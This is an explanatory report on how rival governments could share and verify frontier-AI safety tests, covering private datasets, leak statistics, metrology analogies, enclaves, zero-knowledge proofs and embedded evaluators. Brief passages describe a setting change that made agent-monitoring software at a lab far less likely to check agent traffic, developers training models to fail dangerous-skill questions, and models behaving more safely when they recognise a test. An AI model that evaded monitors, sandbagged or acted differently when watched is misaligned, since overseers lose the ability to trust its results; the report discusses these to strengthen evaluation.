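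Capabilities are also easier to verify than most other things a state might want to check. If a model completes an attack in one team's logged runs but never in the other team's, the model has the ability and the second team's elicitation was too weak. The main exceptions are runs in which the model cheated, for instance by finding the solution online. A partner can't easily make a dangerous model look safe when someone else can test it too. But the partner can still withhold its best elicitation methods, run the agreed test with weaker ones, and learn from the other side's logs.

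Testers of a closed model depend on its developer, which keeps the weights on its own servers. Once the model is on sale, they may be able to buy access like other customers. But the developer can change the model between one team's run and the other's, and it can see the test items, which it could use for training. Some testers can't buy access. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have not offered their services in China.

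Testing a closed model before release requires the developer's consent. American companies have given this consent to the British and American testers, but they seem very unlikely to give it to a Chinese institute, and the US government seems very unlikely to allow it. The loss could also be much larger than with an open model, since the tests might reveal an ability unknown outside the company. If the loss rises to 3 and the benefit stays at 1, the threshold is 0.75. If only one side has access, the other can't repeat the test and would need some proof of which model its partner had tested.

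Reciprocity is easy to judge in a strict parallel test, where both sides run the same items and exchange the same kind of results at the same time. It is harder when members divide the work, because running a model on thousands of prompts and grading its answers in Telugu are different kinds of contribution. A country can contribute usefully without a large institute. For the third exercise, Australia drew on its national science agency, a university and several private organisations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

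The United States and China could start with an open-weight model from each country and the drug-dose test, which would also suit an observer visit. Neither country would need to host visitors or reveal an unreleased model. They would have to agree on the test items and scoring, which would be useful in itself, since even the Network's members found that they scored the same answers differently.

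## Shared reference datasets

A shared reference dataset is a fixed set of test items, usually private, with scoring that the partners agree on beforehand. If several testing bodies run the set on one unchanging model, any difference beyond chance comes from the testers. One body can also use the set to compare models by running it on each new model in the same way. Cooperation gets harder when the questions have to stay secret. The American, British and Singaporean institutes had to compare logs before they could agree on how well Llama-3.1 did school maths, even though those questions were public.

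A private test set gives a dishonest partner more reason to cheat than a parallel test on public items, where there is little to steal. The private set loses its value once developers can train on it. If a leak would do as much harm as the cooperation does good, the trust threshold is 0.50, compared with about 0.17 in the example of a public test. The owner can recover part of the loss from a leak by writing new items.

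Leaked items on weapons or hacking can do harm even if no developer trains on them. A hacking task built on an unfixed software flaw gives an attacker most of what they need to attack anyone who uses the software. A rival can also learn from the items which dangers a government knows about and how well it understands them. Replacing the items doesn't undo these harms, so detecting a leak does little to lower the threshold.

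### Why governments want questions nobody has seen

DualChem, which Scale AI unveiled in October 2026, gives an idea of how much work a private set takes. Scale and the American testing body had announced their partnership about 20 months earlier, in February 2025, under an agreement that lets government and companies do research together. The government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts then selected the 600 questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The partners may not have spent all 20 months on DualChem, but they would need more than a week to replace it.

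Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. Scale sells tests, and Fenkell said it could build more in any field the government cares about, so he has a commercial interest in the claim. But in its July guidance, the Network also recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce contamination, and warns that training on a benchmark's format alone may raise a model's score.

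Models generally answered about half of the DualChem questions correctly, and the best got about 67%. With 600 questions, the margin of error on that top score is about four percentage points. If next year's best model gets 85% and the questions are still secret, the government will have good reason to think that models have become better at chemistry that a poisoner could use. But the government won't be able to tell whether the model has learned chemistry or memorised the answers if the questions have leaked.

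Scale and the government can't keep the questions secret on their own. Developers of closed models can see the questions that testers run on their models, so some may already hold copies of DualChem. Their contracts with Scale determine whether they can keep the questions or train on them. If a foreign government used DualChem, the questions would pass through more staff, more computers and probably more developers, and could leak from any of them.

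Secret items also go out of date. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in these benchmarks no longer give evaluators new information about what models can do. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter more for real-world risks. Partners who want a useful set therefore have to keep writing harder items. This is expensive, but it gives each partner a reason not to leak, since anyone caught leaking will lose access to next year's items.

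### Who holds the items

The simplest arrangement is a full exchange, in which each side gets every item and the answers. Each can then check the other's questions for mistakes and test its own unreleased models without showing them to anyone. But either side can immediately copy everything, and a government could quietly pass the items to its own developers, whose models would then look more reliable or safer than they are. Close allies might accept these risks for a dataset on drug doses, but rivals are unlikely to accept them for one on hacking.

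A neutral custodian could hold the test items instead, run them on the models and send back only the scores. This works well for open-weight models, because the custodian can download and test them on its own machines. For a closed model, either the developer has to give the custodian the model's weights, its most valuable file, or the custodian has to send the secret items to the developer. Secure hardware might make both unnecessary, and Bucknall and colleagues mention early proofs of concept for test environments that keep the test data private.

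Both sides also have to trust the custodian. Beijing wouldn't consider a member of the Network neutral, and Washington would have similar doubts about an institute in China. Whichever custodian they chose would be an obvious target for spies, because it would hold the only full copy of a dangerous dataset. If the custodian reports only total scores, nobody else can find the faulty questions or work out why two results differ. Reporting results item by item requires describing the items, and each description reveals a little of the dataset.

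The two sides could also each contribute half the items and swap them. A partner that leaks the other's half risks having its own leaked in return. They can swap in small batches, as Schelling suggested, and stop if one side's questions are poor. This is the only arrangement that automatically brings in two languages and two ideas of what counts as a good answer.

Each side still knows its own half of the questions in advance, and its developers may have seen them. Suppose an American model gets 80% of the American questions right and 70% of the Chinese ones. The American questions might be easier. If so, a Chinese model should do better on them too. If the Chinese model does better on the Chinese questions, both governments may have shown their developers the questions, but each model may also be better at questions in the language and style it has seen most. The partners would have to translate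 the questions and test the models again to find out.

With a sealed set, one side keeps the items secret but publishes a hash of the file before any testing. After the test, the owner shows the items to its partner, who recomputes the hash to confirm that they haven't changed. This prevents the owner from looking at the scores and then dropping questions on which a company it favours did badly.

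A hash doesn't show that the questions are good, that the owner kept them from its own developers before sealing them, or that the reported scores are real. An owner could also seal ten different sets and open only the one with the most convenient results, so the partners should agree beforehand on the number of sets. Opening a set also reveals its items to the partner, so it can't be used again as an unseen test for that partner.

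The owner can avoid disclosing the whole set by publishing a separate hash for each item. It should add a random string to each item before hashing it, so that no one can confirm a guess at a short item by checking it against the hash. Suppose 30 of the set's 600 items are unfair, and the partner picks 60 at random for the owner to disclose. The partner then has about a 96% chance of seeing at least one unfair item. The owner retires the 60 disclosed items and keeps the other 540 secret. For dangerous subjects, even 60 may be too many, and the partners might have to limit the check to items that reveal little.

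### How to tell that a model has trained on the items

Partners can prepare to detect a leak before they share anything. Suppose they write 800 questions, assign them at random to two halves, share one half and lock the other away. A year later, a new model answers 81% of the 400 shared questions correctly and 70% of the 400 withheld ones. The model answered different questions in each half, so the paired test doesn't apply, but the ordinary formula for comparing two pass rates does:

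*z* = (0.81 − 0.70) / √(0.81 × 0.19/400 + 0.70 × 0.30/400) ≈ 3.6

If the model were equally good at both halves, chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in 3,000. The method needs many questions. With 40 in each half, the same percentages would give a *z* of only about 1.2, which is too small to rule out chance.

A government that checks many models should also expect some false alarms. If it tests 30 clean models and flags every *z* above 2 or below −2, it will wrongly flag one or two of them on average. It should therefore set a higher threshold, such as 3.6 in either direction, before it makes a complaint.

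The random assignment is essential, because otherwise the partners might have shared their easier questions. They can check whether the two halves are equally difficult by testing an older open-weight model released before the questions were written. If that model does equally well on both halves, difficulty probably doesn't explain the gap.

A large negative *z* is also suspicious when the test measures a dangerous skill, because a developer that trained its model to fail the shared questions would get a lower score on them than on the withheld ones. A *z* near zero is only mildly reassuring, because someone may have leaked both halves, or the developer may have trained on so many similar questions that the model improved equally on both.

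The withheld half also becomes less useful with each test of a closed model, because the test may expose the questions to another developer. The partners could expose fewer questions per test by using only 100 at a time, but the same pass rates would then give a *z* of only about 2.2.

A *z* of 3.6 is strong evidence that the shared questions, or something very like them, got into the model's training data, but it doesn't prove that anyone cheated. A contractor might have pasted the questions into a chatbot for help with grading. The developer might have automatically added its customers' queries, including the testers' own, to its training data. Or the developer might have bought practice questions from a supplier that had seen the shared half and written similar ones. In each of these cases the model's score is unreliable, even though nobody in either government has acted in bad faith.

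The partners can narrow down the source of a leak by giving each recipient different questions. If the model does unusually well only on the questions that went to one government, they probably leaked through that government's copy. But this wouldn't show whether a minister, a careless engineer or a foreign hacker was responsible. Bucknall and colleagues point to research on verifying whether a developer trained a model on a particular dataset. Such verification would provide more direct evidence, but the developer would presumably have to open its training records, and a guilty developer would have a strong reason to refuse.

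A state that overinterprets *z* could end a useful exchange because of someone else's mistake. It would do better to retire the leaked questions, ask its partner how the leak might have happened, and share fewer questions next time.

### How rivals compare kilograms

Even if the items stay secret, the partners have to decide whether their results agree. Metrologists, the scientists who maintain units of measurement, have a procedure for this that both American and Chinese institutes use.

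In 1999, the directors of national measurement institutes signed a mutual recognition arrangement. Its aims include establishing how closely national standards match, so that countries can accept each other's calibration certificates, according to NSAI's *The essential points of the BIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement (MRA)*. The American institute, NIST, also houses the American AI testing body. NIST's *Information about the International Comparisons Database* records that it signed in Paris on 14 October 1999, and its *CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement* confirms that it is a signatory. China's National Institute of Metrology has taken part since the same day, according to *État Membre : Chine* from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). The arrangement began with 38 member states and covered 258 institutes by January 2021, according to BIPM's *Revised CIPM MRA documents*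 (2021).

The technical basis of the arrangement is a series of key comparisons, in which laboratories measure the same quantity and see how far each result is from a reference value. Since 2019, a fixed value of the Planck constant, a constant of nature, has defined the kilogram, so a laboratory with the right equipment can produce its own. *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) describes the third check on whether these kilograms match. Ten laboratories, including BIPM, each measured one or two weights of about a kilogram. The others sent theirs to BIPM, which compared all the weights with one of its own. NIST and several others used Kibble balances, which balance a weight against an electromagnetic force. NIM used a variant called a joule balance, and three laboratories used spheres of purified silicon.

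The reference value was an average of the results, in which more certain results counted for more. These are four of the ten laboratories, with distances and uncertainties in micrograms (millionths of a gram):

| Laboratory | Distance from the reference value | Uncertainty of that distance (about 95%) | Distance divided by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, United States | −4.3 | 23.6 | 0.18 |
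| NIM, China | −21.5 | 57.2 | 0.38 |
| METAS, Switzerland | −40.4 | 107.5 | 0.38 |
| NRC, Canada | +20.2 | 19.8 | 1.02 |

The American and Chinese kilograms differ by about 17 micrograms, well within the uncertainty. Both institutes also took part in the two earlier rounds. China's NIM was 12 micrograms below the reference value in BIPM's *CCM.M-K8.2019* and 17 above it in BIPM's *CCM.M-K8.2021*. Its uncertainty fell over the three rounds from 90 micrograms to 80 and then to 57.

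### The E score

The last column of the table is a form of a score that metrologists call E, or the normalized error. The usual formula compares a laboratory's result *x* with a reference value that somebody else established:

*E* = |*x* − ref| / √(*U*² + *U*ref²)

*U* and *U*ref are the expanded uncertainties of the two values. Combined, they give an interval of about 95%, as LabRulez, a trade website for laboratories, explains. If *E* is above 1, the two values disagree, according to GCMTS's help page.

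Suppose a testing body finds that a model passes 0.72 ± 0.06 of the items in a shared set, while the reference value is 0.65 ± 0.04. *E*, the difference divided by the combined uncertainty, is then 0.07/√(0.0036 + 0.0016), or about 0.97, so the two values barely agree.

The calculation changes if the testing body's own result is part of the reference value, as it usually is in a key comparison. That result pulls the reference value towards itself, so a gap of 0.07 is more serious than it looks. Stock and colleagues therefore subtract the squared uncertainties instead of adding them. The example becomes 0.07/√(0.0036 − 0.0016), or about 1.57, and the two results no longer count as consistent. Partners should therefore decide whose results count towards the reference value before testing begins.

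The institutes also need to decide what the uncertainty covers. The kilogram comparison leaves out errors that affect all the weights equally, because these cancel when the laboratories compare results. In an AI comparison on identical items, the effect of drawing easy or hard questions cancels too. The ±0.06 should cover what differs between institutes, such as prompts, graders and the randomness of the model's answers. If it also covered the choice of questions, the institutes would appear to agree more often than they do.

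A laboratory can also get a good score by claiming a large uncertainty. The Swiss kilogram was twice as far from the reference value as the Canadian one, but Switzerland claimed a much larger uncertainty and scored far better. (With ten laboratories and 95% intervals, one result slightly outside its interval, like Canada's, is unremarkable, and the results as a whole passed a consistency test.) An AI institute could do the same by reporting a pass rate of 0.72 ± 0.50, which would be consistent with almost any other institute's result.

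Metrologists have rules that make it hard for laboratories to adjust or withdraw bad results. BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021) requires each laboratory to justify its uncertainty with a full list of sources of error. If a result looks wrong, the organisers ask the laboratory to check its arithmetic without telling it the size or direction of the anomaly, so it can't simply adjust the result in the right direction. The laboratory generally can't withdraw a bad result unless it can give a reason other than its own performance. If the result contradicts the accuracy the laboratory advertises and the laboratory doesn't fix the problem within six months, its regional organisation asks for its claims to be greyed out in the public database.

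These rules leave some room for judgement. The results for NIM's two weights differed by 195 micrograms, far more than they should have. NIM rechecked its figures and found nothing wrong, and Stock and colleagues couldn't identify a clear cause either. They suggest that one weight might have changed after its first weighing, and they agreed with NIM to leave it out. This was a generous reading of a rule that requires a clear failure, but Stock and colleagues name the weight in their report, give its result and explain why they excluded it. American and Chinese AI testers could learn from this too, since an exclusion damages trust less if it is published than if the other side discovers it later.

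The comparison also included a laboratory from Taiwan, whose status is disputed, under the name Chinese Taipei. Its result appears in the report but doesn't count towards the reference value, because Chinese Taipei is an associate and not a full member. An AI comparison could likewise report newcomers' results without counting them towards the reference value.

### What an AI score lacks

An open-weight model is in some ways better than a metal weight for comparing results between institutes, because each institute can have an identical copy that doesn't change in transit.

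But no physical constant determines how many DualChem questions a model should answer correctly. A reference value for an AI test would therefore only be the average of the participating institutes' results, and a grading model as lenient as the one in the Network's second exercise could skew all of those results.

Metrologists sometimes rely on agreement too. In 2017, the eight best measurements of the Planck constant were inconsistent. The responsible committee decided that until the kilogram experiments agree well enough, institutes should base their calibrations on a "consensus value", which it updates after each comparison. The laboratories are all trying to measure the same thing, and measurements made with a balance and with a silicon sphere are unlikely to have the same error. The closest equivalent for AI would be to measure a skill by different methods, such as automatically graded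 questions, expert review of answers, and an experiment on whether people work better with the model's help.

An AI reference value can also go out of date even if the model stays the same. If testers find a better way to prompt the model in 2028, it might pass 80% of the items instead of 65%. An institute that reported 80% would fail the E test because it had prompted the model better than the others. Partners should therefore attach a date and a fixed set of instructions to the reference value, and separately report the best result anyone has achieved.

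Institutes could partly establish a reliable reference point by building a model with a known property. One institute might train a small model to know 50 invented facts, or hide a backdoor in it, and then see which of the other institutes find the facts or the backdoor. This would show which testers are good at finding planted properties, though it wouldn't show that they can find dangers nobody planted.

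AI testers' incentives also differ from those of metrology institutes. Neither the US nor China gains anything from an inaccurate kilogram, so NIST and NIM can accept a reference value that depends partly on each other's measurements. In AI testing, a government may well want its own companies' models to look safe and its rival's to look dangerous. A first comparison of AI testers would therefore be easier with an old open-weight model from a third country, such as one of Mistral's.

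## Checking a foreign test result without receiving the model

Any institute can download an old Mistral model and repeat a partner's test on it. Governments worry more about new closed models, whose developers won't send the weights abroad, so a foreign government has to judge a result it can't reproduce.

Suppose American testers report that a company's unreleased model refused 564 of 600 dangerous requests. A British minister who relies on this result is accepting three claims:

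- The Americans tested the model they name, and not an earlier or more cautious version.
- They ran the test as described, with all 600 requests and the stated settings, and counted correctly.
- The model that the company later offers to customers is the one they tested.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, divide the problem in much the same way. They point out that a company may be tempted to substitute a different model because the one that did well in the test may cost more to run. A company can also change the model innocently, for instance by retraining it a week after the test.

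### Sending an evaluator

The developer can let an outside evaluator work in its offices, with access to its systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this an embedded assessment. To check a test result, the evaluator could watch the staff load the model, compare the score with the logs of every run, and return months later to see which model customers are using. The foreign government would get a written report.

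An evaluator can also find problems that nobody thought to ask about. In March 2026 an employee of METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor its internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting made the company's software misclassify the agents' traffic, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. According to METR, this flaw was "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

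An evaluator can only examine what the developer provides. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The developer also risks evaluators overhearing secrets unrelated to their work. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed devices, escorts, and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor.

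The foreign government also has to trust the evaluator, so researchers are looking for technical checks. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal checks aren't feasible yet, but they argue that physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often replace them.

### A hash of the weights

Before the test, the developer can publish a hash of the model's weights file, as the owner of a sealed dataset does for its questions. The foreign government can't check this hash itself, because it doesn't have the file.

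Someone the government trusts therefore has to compute the hash on the machine that runs the test, and again on the machines that serve customers. Otherwise, the hash shows only that the developer has some file.

Changing a single weight out of billions changes the hash. Companies often compress their models to run them more cheaply, which changes the weights, so an honest company could easily fail the check. The hash also doesn't cover the model's standing instructions or the filters that block dangerous questions. A company could remove these after testers checked the model's refusals and the hash would still match, so the partners should hash them too.

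### Secure hardware

Some processors can run software in an enclave, a sealed area whose memory is encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip can also sign a record of the software it loaded, using a stored secret key from its manufacturer.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use this to test a model that the testers can't see with questions that the developer can't see. When the enclave starts, it signs a record of its software and a new encryption key. The developer and the testers check that this is the software they approved. The developer then uploads the encrypted weights, and the testers upload their encrypted questions and code. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result, with a signed record that links the result to hashes of the model, the questions and the code. This record goes into a public log. When the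 developer later offers the model from an enclave, the enclave won't run weights whose hash differs from the one in the log, so customers can check that they are using the tested model.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this on a compressed version of Llama-3.1 with 8 billion weights. They used Amazon enclaves that run on ordinary processors, which are slow at this kind of work. The enclave handled 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip without an enclave. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. (The paper's introduction gives a factor of 21.7, but that figure matches an ordinary processor without the enclave.) If each of the 600 requests used 500 tokens, the test would take about 45 hours and cost about $17. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics chips with built-in enclaves could reduce the extra cost to a factor of about five.

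Google has since tried such a chip. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside testers had evaluated a closed Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in an enclave. The testers were AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which used its own private questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester saw the weights, and Google did not see the questions or the answers. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the British institute had used only public material and the old model GPT-2.

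A foreign testing body has therefore already tested an American company's closed model without showing the company its questions. But the model, Flash-Lite, was hardly a frontier model by then, since it was the cheapest in a 2025 family and fit on one chip.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the pilot's technical report in more detail. Google and the testers could hide parts of their code from each other if the hidden parts used only approved functions with no network connection. Some of Google's code didn't meet this condition, but AVERI agreed to go ahead anyway. Google's services also signed and checked the enclave's record, so the testers still had to trust Google to some extent. The report puts the computing overhead below 5%, but this figure comes from Nvidia's measurements of the chip. Legal agreements and code review were the larger expense. The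 partners published no safety score for the model.

Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have broken enclaves before, and a Chinese tester might reasonably worry that an American agency has a copy of an American manufacturer's key. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each party can decide which record to believe. But if someone breaks any one of the enclaves, the weights and questions can leak. An American company could use a Chinese chip to convince Beijing of a result, but it would have to load its weights onto that chip. More generally, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds little clarity about how to combine methods so that they cover each other's weak points instead of creating new ones.

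### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. The developer first publishes a commitment to its model's weights, which works much like a hash. It then translates the model's calculations into equations and proves that the committed weights produce a given answer to a given question. Anyone can check the proof, usually within seconds, without having to trust a chip manufacturer.

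Creating the proof takes a lot of computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects the figures that developers of different systems have reported for this, but warns that they aren't directly comparable because the systems differ in security and other settings.

| System | Weights in the model | Hardware | Reported proving speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | 124 million | Server processor | 174 tokens per minute |
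| DeepProve | 270 million | Server processor | 86 tokens per minute |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | One graphics chip | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens |
| Attestable (a company's own claim) | 31 billion | One graphics chip | 53 tokens per second |

At zkLLM's speed, proving 600 answers of 500 tokens each would take about 33 hours on one chip. For a hacking test with a limit of 100 million tokens, like the one for Kimi K3, proving a single attempt that used the full limit would take about 450 days. The newest system's claimed speed would reduce this to about three weeks, but the claim comes from a blog post that no independent researchers have reviewed. The strongest models are probably much larger than any in the table.

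Some published estimates are more pessimistic. *DiFR* (2025) cites a calculation that zkLLM would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. The calculation assumes a separate 803-second proof for every token, but newer systems can prove a whole answer at once.

Proving time also rises more slowly than model size in at least one system. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving a 512-token challenge took 15.7 seconds for the smallest model and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion weights, about eight times as long for a model about 100 times as large. However, the proofs covered only some of the model's operations.

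Partners can get faster proofs if they accept a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a new method with zkLLM on a model with 7 billion weights. zkLLM took 388 seconds to create a proof. The new method took about 6 milliseconds to commit to the whole calculation, and even less time for each part it had to reveal. But its proofs are larger, and it replaces cryptographic assumptions with "separability" assumptions, which other researchers have had much less time to attack.

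South and colleagues describe how a proof could also show that the company still uses the tested model. A customer picks an answer it has received and asks the company to prove that the committed weights can produce it. The company can deliver answers immediately and create proofs only when someone asks. If customers choose the answers at random, they are likely to eventually catch a company that often substitutes another model. South and colleagues demonstrated their system only on small models, including a language model similar to GPT-2.

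### Rechecking a random sample

A government can save most of this effort by checking only some of the results. The testers first commit to the complete list of results, for instance by publishing its hash. The foreign government then picks results at random, and the testers have to repeat or prove them. If the testers knew the sample in advance, they could report those results honestly and falsify the rest.

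If a share *q* of the results is false and the government rechecks *k* of them, the probability of finding at least one false result is approximately

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

If 5% of the results are false and the government rechecks 60 at random, the chance of finding at least one false result is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. The total number of results hardly matters, so 60 rechecks work almost as well for a test with 60,000 items as for one with 6,000. But if only 1% of the results are false, the chance falls to about 45%, and the government would need about 300 rechecks to get back to 95%.

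For a pass rate, missing such a small fraud does little harm, because falsifying 1% of the results changes the score by at most one percentage point. A single result can matter much more in a test of dangerous skills. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one attempt out of ten. If the testers had reported that attempt as a failure, a government that rechecked six of the ten would have had a 40% chance of missing it. Running the attempt again might not have helped, since the model usually failed. For such tests, the government needs the complete logs.

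This randomness also makes ordinary samples harder to interpret. Suppose that 10% of honest results come out differently when someone repeats them, while false results always do. Among 60 rechecks, the government should expect about six mismatches if everyone is honest and about nine if 5% of the results are false. It couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart. With 400 rechecks, it should expect 40 or 58, a much clearer difference. Testers can remove much of this noise by recording the random numbers the model used and making the hardware behave identically each time.

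Someone still needs access to the model to repeat the items, either as a resident evaluator or through an enclave. Alternatively, the developer could supply zero-knowledge proofs for the sample alone. Proving 60 answers with zkLLM would take a little over three hours instead of 33.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A bad test can pass all these checks. If the 600 requests are all in English, even a perfect proof doesn't show whether the model refuses them in Telugu. If the testers set a low token limit on a hacking task, the enclave will sign an accurate record of a weak attempt. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models for deception, has warned that a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave more safely than it does in ordinary use.

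A proof is valid even if the testers ran the test several times and published only the most reassuring result. The partners would therefore have to agree in advance that the public log will include every run, and an on-site evaluator might have to check that it does.

### The debate about embedded evaluators

In September 2026 several companies promised to give such evaluators access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company was "unilaterally committing" to it. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Charnock and colleagues also report general support from Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. NPR reports that executives of six American companies signed a White House document later that month, which includes a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

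Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo says it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if companies accepted this argument.

More than 100 people, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter about the terms. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five:

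1. Evaluators should be independent. AI companies shouldn't own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings.
2. Each company should host several organisations with different expertise and let them disclose disagreements.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies may only redact material for limited reasons, such as security and privacy, and within a time limit.
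4. Companies shouldn't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and funding should continue after such findings.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

The signatories include the heads of several evaluation organisations, which would benefit from more access and secure funding. But the conditions address real weaknesses. NPR found that evaluators face an imbalance of power and potential conflicts of interest, and no uniform rules protect them. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts free use of their models. Its director, Miles Brundage, has suggested that companies could pay for audits without being allowed to choose the auditor.

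Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the main objection in its title and raises the question of how to ensure that the results of such access are useful. In the OpenAI investigation, for example, METR and Redwood had access, but the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen during training, so their access produced no evidence on that question.

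Giving evaluators specific claims to check is one way to get more evidence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and publish the results. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to stay permanently, publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and say whether any redactions affect their conclusions.

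### Could a foreign government rely on them?

An allied government could learn a lot from such reports but would have little control over them. The company invites the evaluators and can redact details for security reasons, and those may well be the details a foreign government most wants to know. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators eventually take serious unresolved concerns to "an appropriate government body". For an American company, that would presumably be an American body, and the British government might hear about the problem only later.

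The International Atomic Energy Agency offers a partial model for rivals. Its inspectors visit nuclear facilities for an international organisation, and the inspected state can reject individual inspectors, limit them to agreed locations and send someone to accompany them. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI instead worked for private American nonprofits, by agreement with the companies. Beijing has little reason to believe them, and Washington would be just as sceptical of a Chinese evaluator at Moonshot AI. The September commitments also came only from American companies, and China has promised nothing comparable in return.

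A foreign government could trust evaluators' answers more if it asked a narrow question, such as whether the hash of the model on the company's customer-facing servers matches the one in the signed test record. It could also ask for a second evaluator from a country it trusts. The Forum's conditions already call for several organisations, though they don't mention nationality. If two evaluators with no common employer or government computed the same hash, the company would have to mislead or corrupt both to hide a substitution.

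## Formal recognition of equivalence

Recognition of equivalence is a government's formal decision to accept a foreign test result, testing body or rule in place of its own. Without it, a government may still run its own test before acting on a foreign result, even if it is satisfied that the result is genuine. No two countries are known to have recognized equivalence for frontier AI. Countries have done so for telephones, medicines, chemicals and aircraft, with mixed results.

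### Accepting a result, a testing body or a rule

Suppose a company wants to release a model in both Britain and Japan. In this invented example, Britain requires extra safeguards if a model solves more than 50 of 100 hacking tasks, and Japan requires them if it solves more than 30. British testers find that the model solves 40.

If Japan accepts the British result, it treats the 40 as accurate but applies its own limit. The company has to add safeguards in Japan but not in Britain.

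If Japan accepts the British institute as a testing body, the institute can test any model against Japanese requirements, perhaps with some tasks in Japanese, and Japan will rely on its findings. The Japanese limit still applies, so the company has to add safeguards.

If Japan accepts the British rule as equal to its own, any model that meets the British limit also counts as meeting the Japanese one. The company can then release its model in Japan without extra safeguards, even though the model solves ten more tasks than the Japanese limit allows.

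The table shows what happens if Britain does the same for Japan.

| What they accept | Japan | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Each other's results | Saves one test, but may let a dangerous model through if the British figure is too low | Saves a test when Japan has tested a model first, with the same risk |
| Each other's testing bodies | Saves many tests, but a bad habit at the British institute affects all of them | Saves many tests too, but its staff have to learn Japanese requirements and accept audits |
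| Each other's rules | Spares companies a second set of rules, but gives up its stricter limit | Risks little, because a model within the Japanese limit is also within the British one |

Countries rarely accept each other's rules. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016), a study for the OECD, found only two cases for goods: the EU's internal market and an arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. Both depend on unusually deep economic integration and shared institutions.

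The study counted more than 130 narrower agreements, in which countries only accept each other's testing bodies. A laboratory in the exporting country tests a product against the importing country's rules, and neither country changes its safety goals.

A country can also recognize foreign testing bodies without an agreement. Japan has designated seven, including some in China, to test products under its laws on electrical appliances and materials. This avoids a negotiation, but Correia de Brito and colleagues note that the choice of bodies can seem arbitrary when there is no clear procedure. Japan also gets no recognition for its own laboratories in return.

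### How states negotiate recognition

The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition between the European Community and the United States* (1998) was the first major mutual recognition agreement to cover several sectors, and other countries soon imitated it. The two parties signed it in London on 18 May 1998, and it took effect on 1 December. Its clauses give a good idea of what two AI testing bodies would have to settle.

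The first step would be to set the scope. The 1998 agreement has a general framework and six sector annexes, each listing the products, laws and testing bodies it covers. An AI agreement could likewise have an annex for one test, such as a particular set of hacking tasks, and cover nothing else.

The two sides then compare their requirements, which don't have to be identical. The *EC-U.S. MRA Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices (GMPs)* defines two inspection systems as equivalent if they are comparable enough for an inspection report to show whether a factory meets the other side's requirements. In AI testing, a country that normally allows five attempts at each task could accept a result based on ten, as long as the report also gives the score for five.

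A trial period follows. In the 1998 agreement, it lasted 18 months for recreational boats, two years for electrical and telecommunications products, and three years for medicines and medical devices. The duty to accept foreign results began only after the trial had succeeded. AI testers could run parallel tests during the trial and start relying on each other only if their results agreed.

Each side also assesses the other's testing bodies. Under the 1998 agreement, a government proposes a body, and the other side has 60 days to accept it or object with documented evidence. The proposing government must audit its bodies regularly, and the two sides can agree to conduct some audits jointly.

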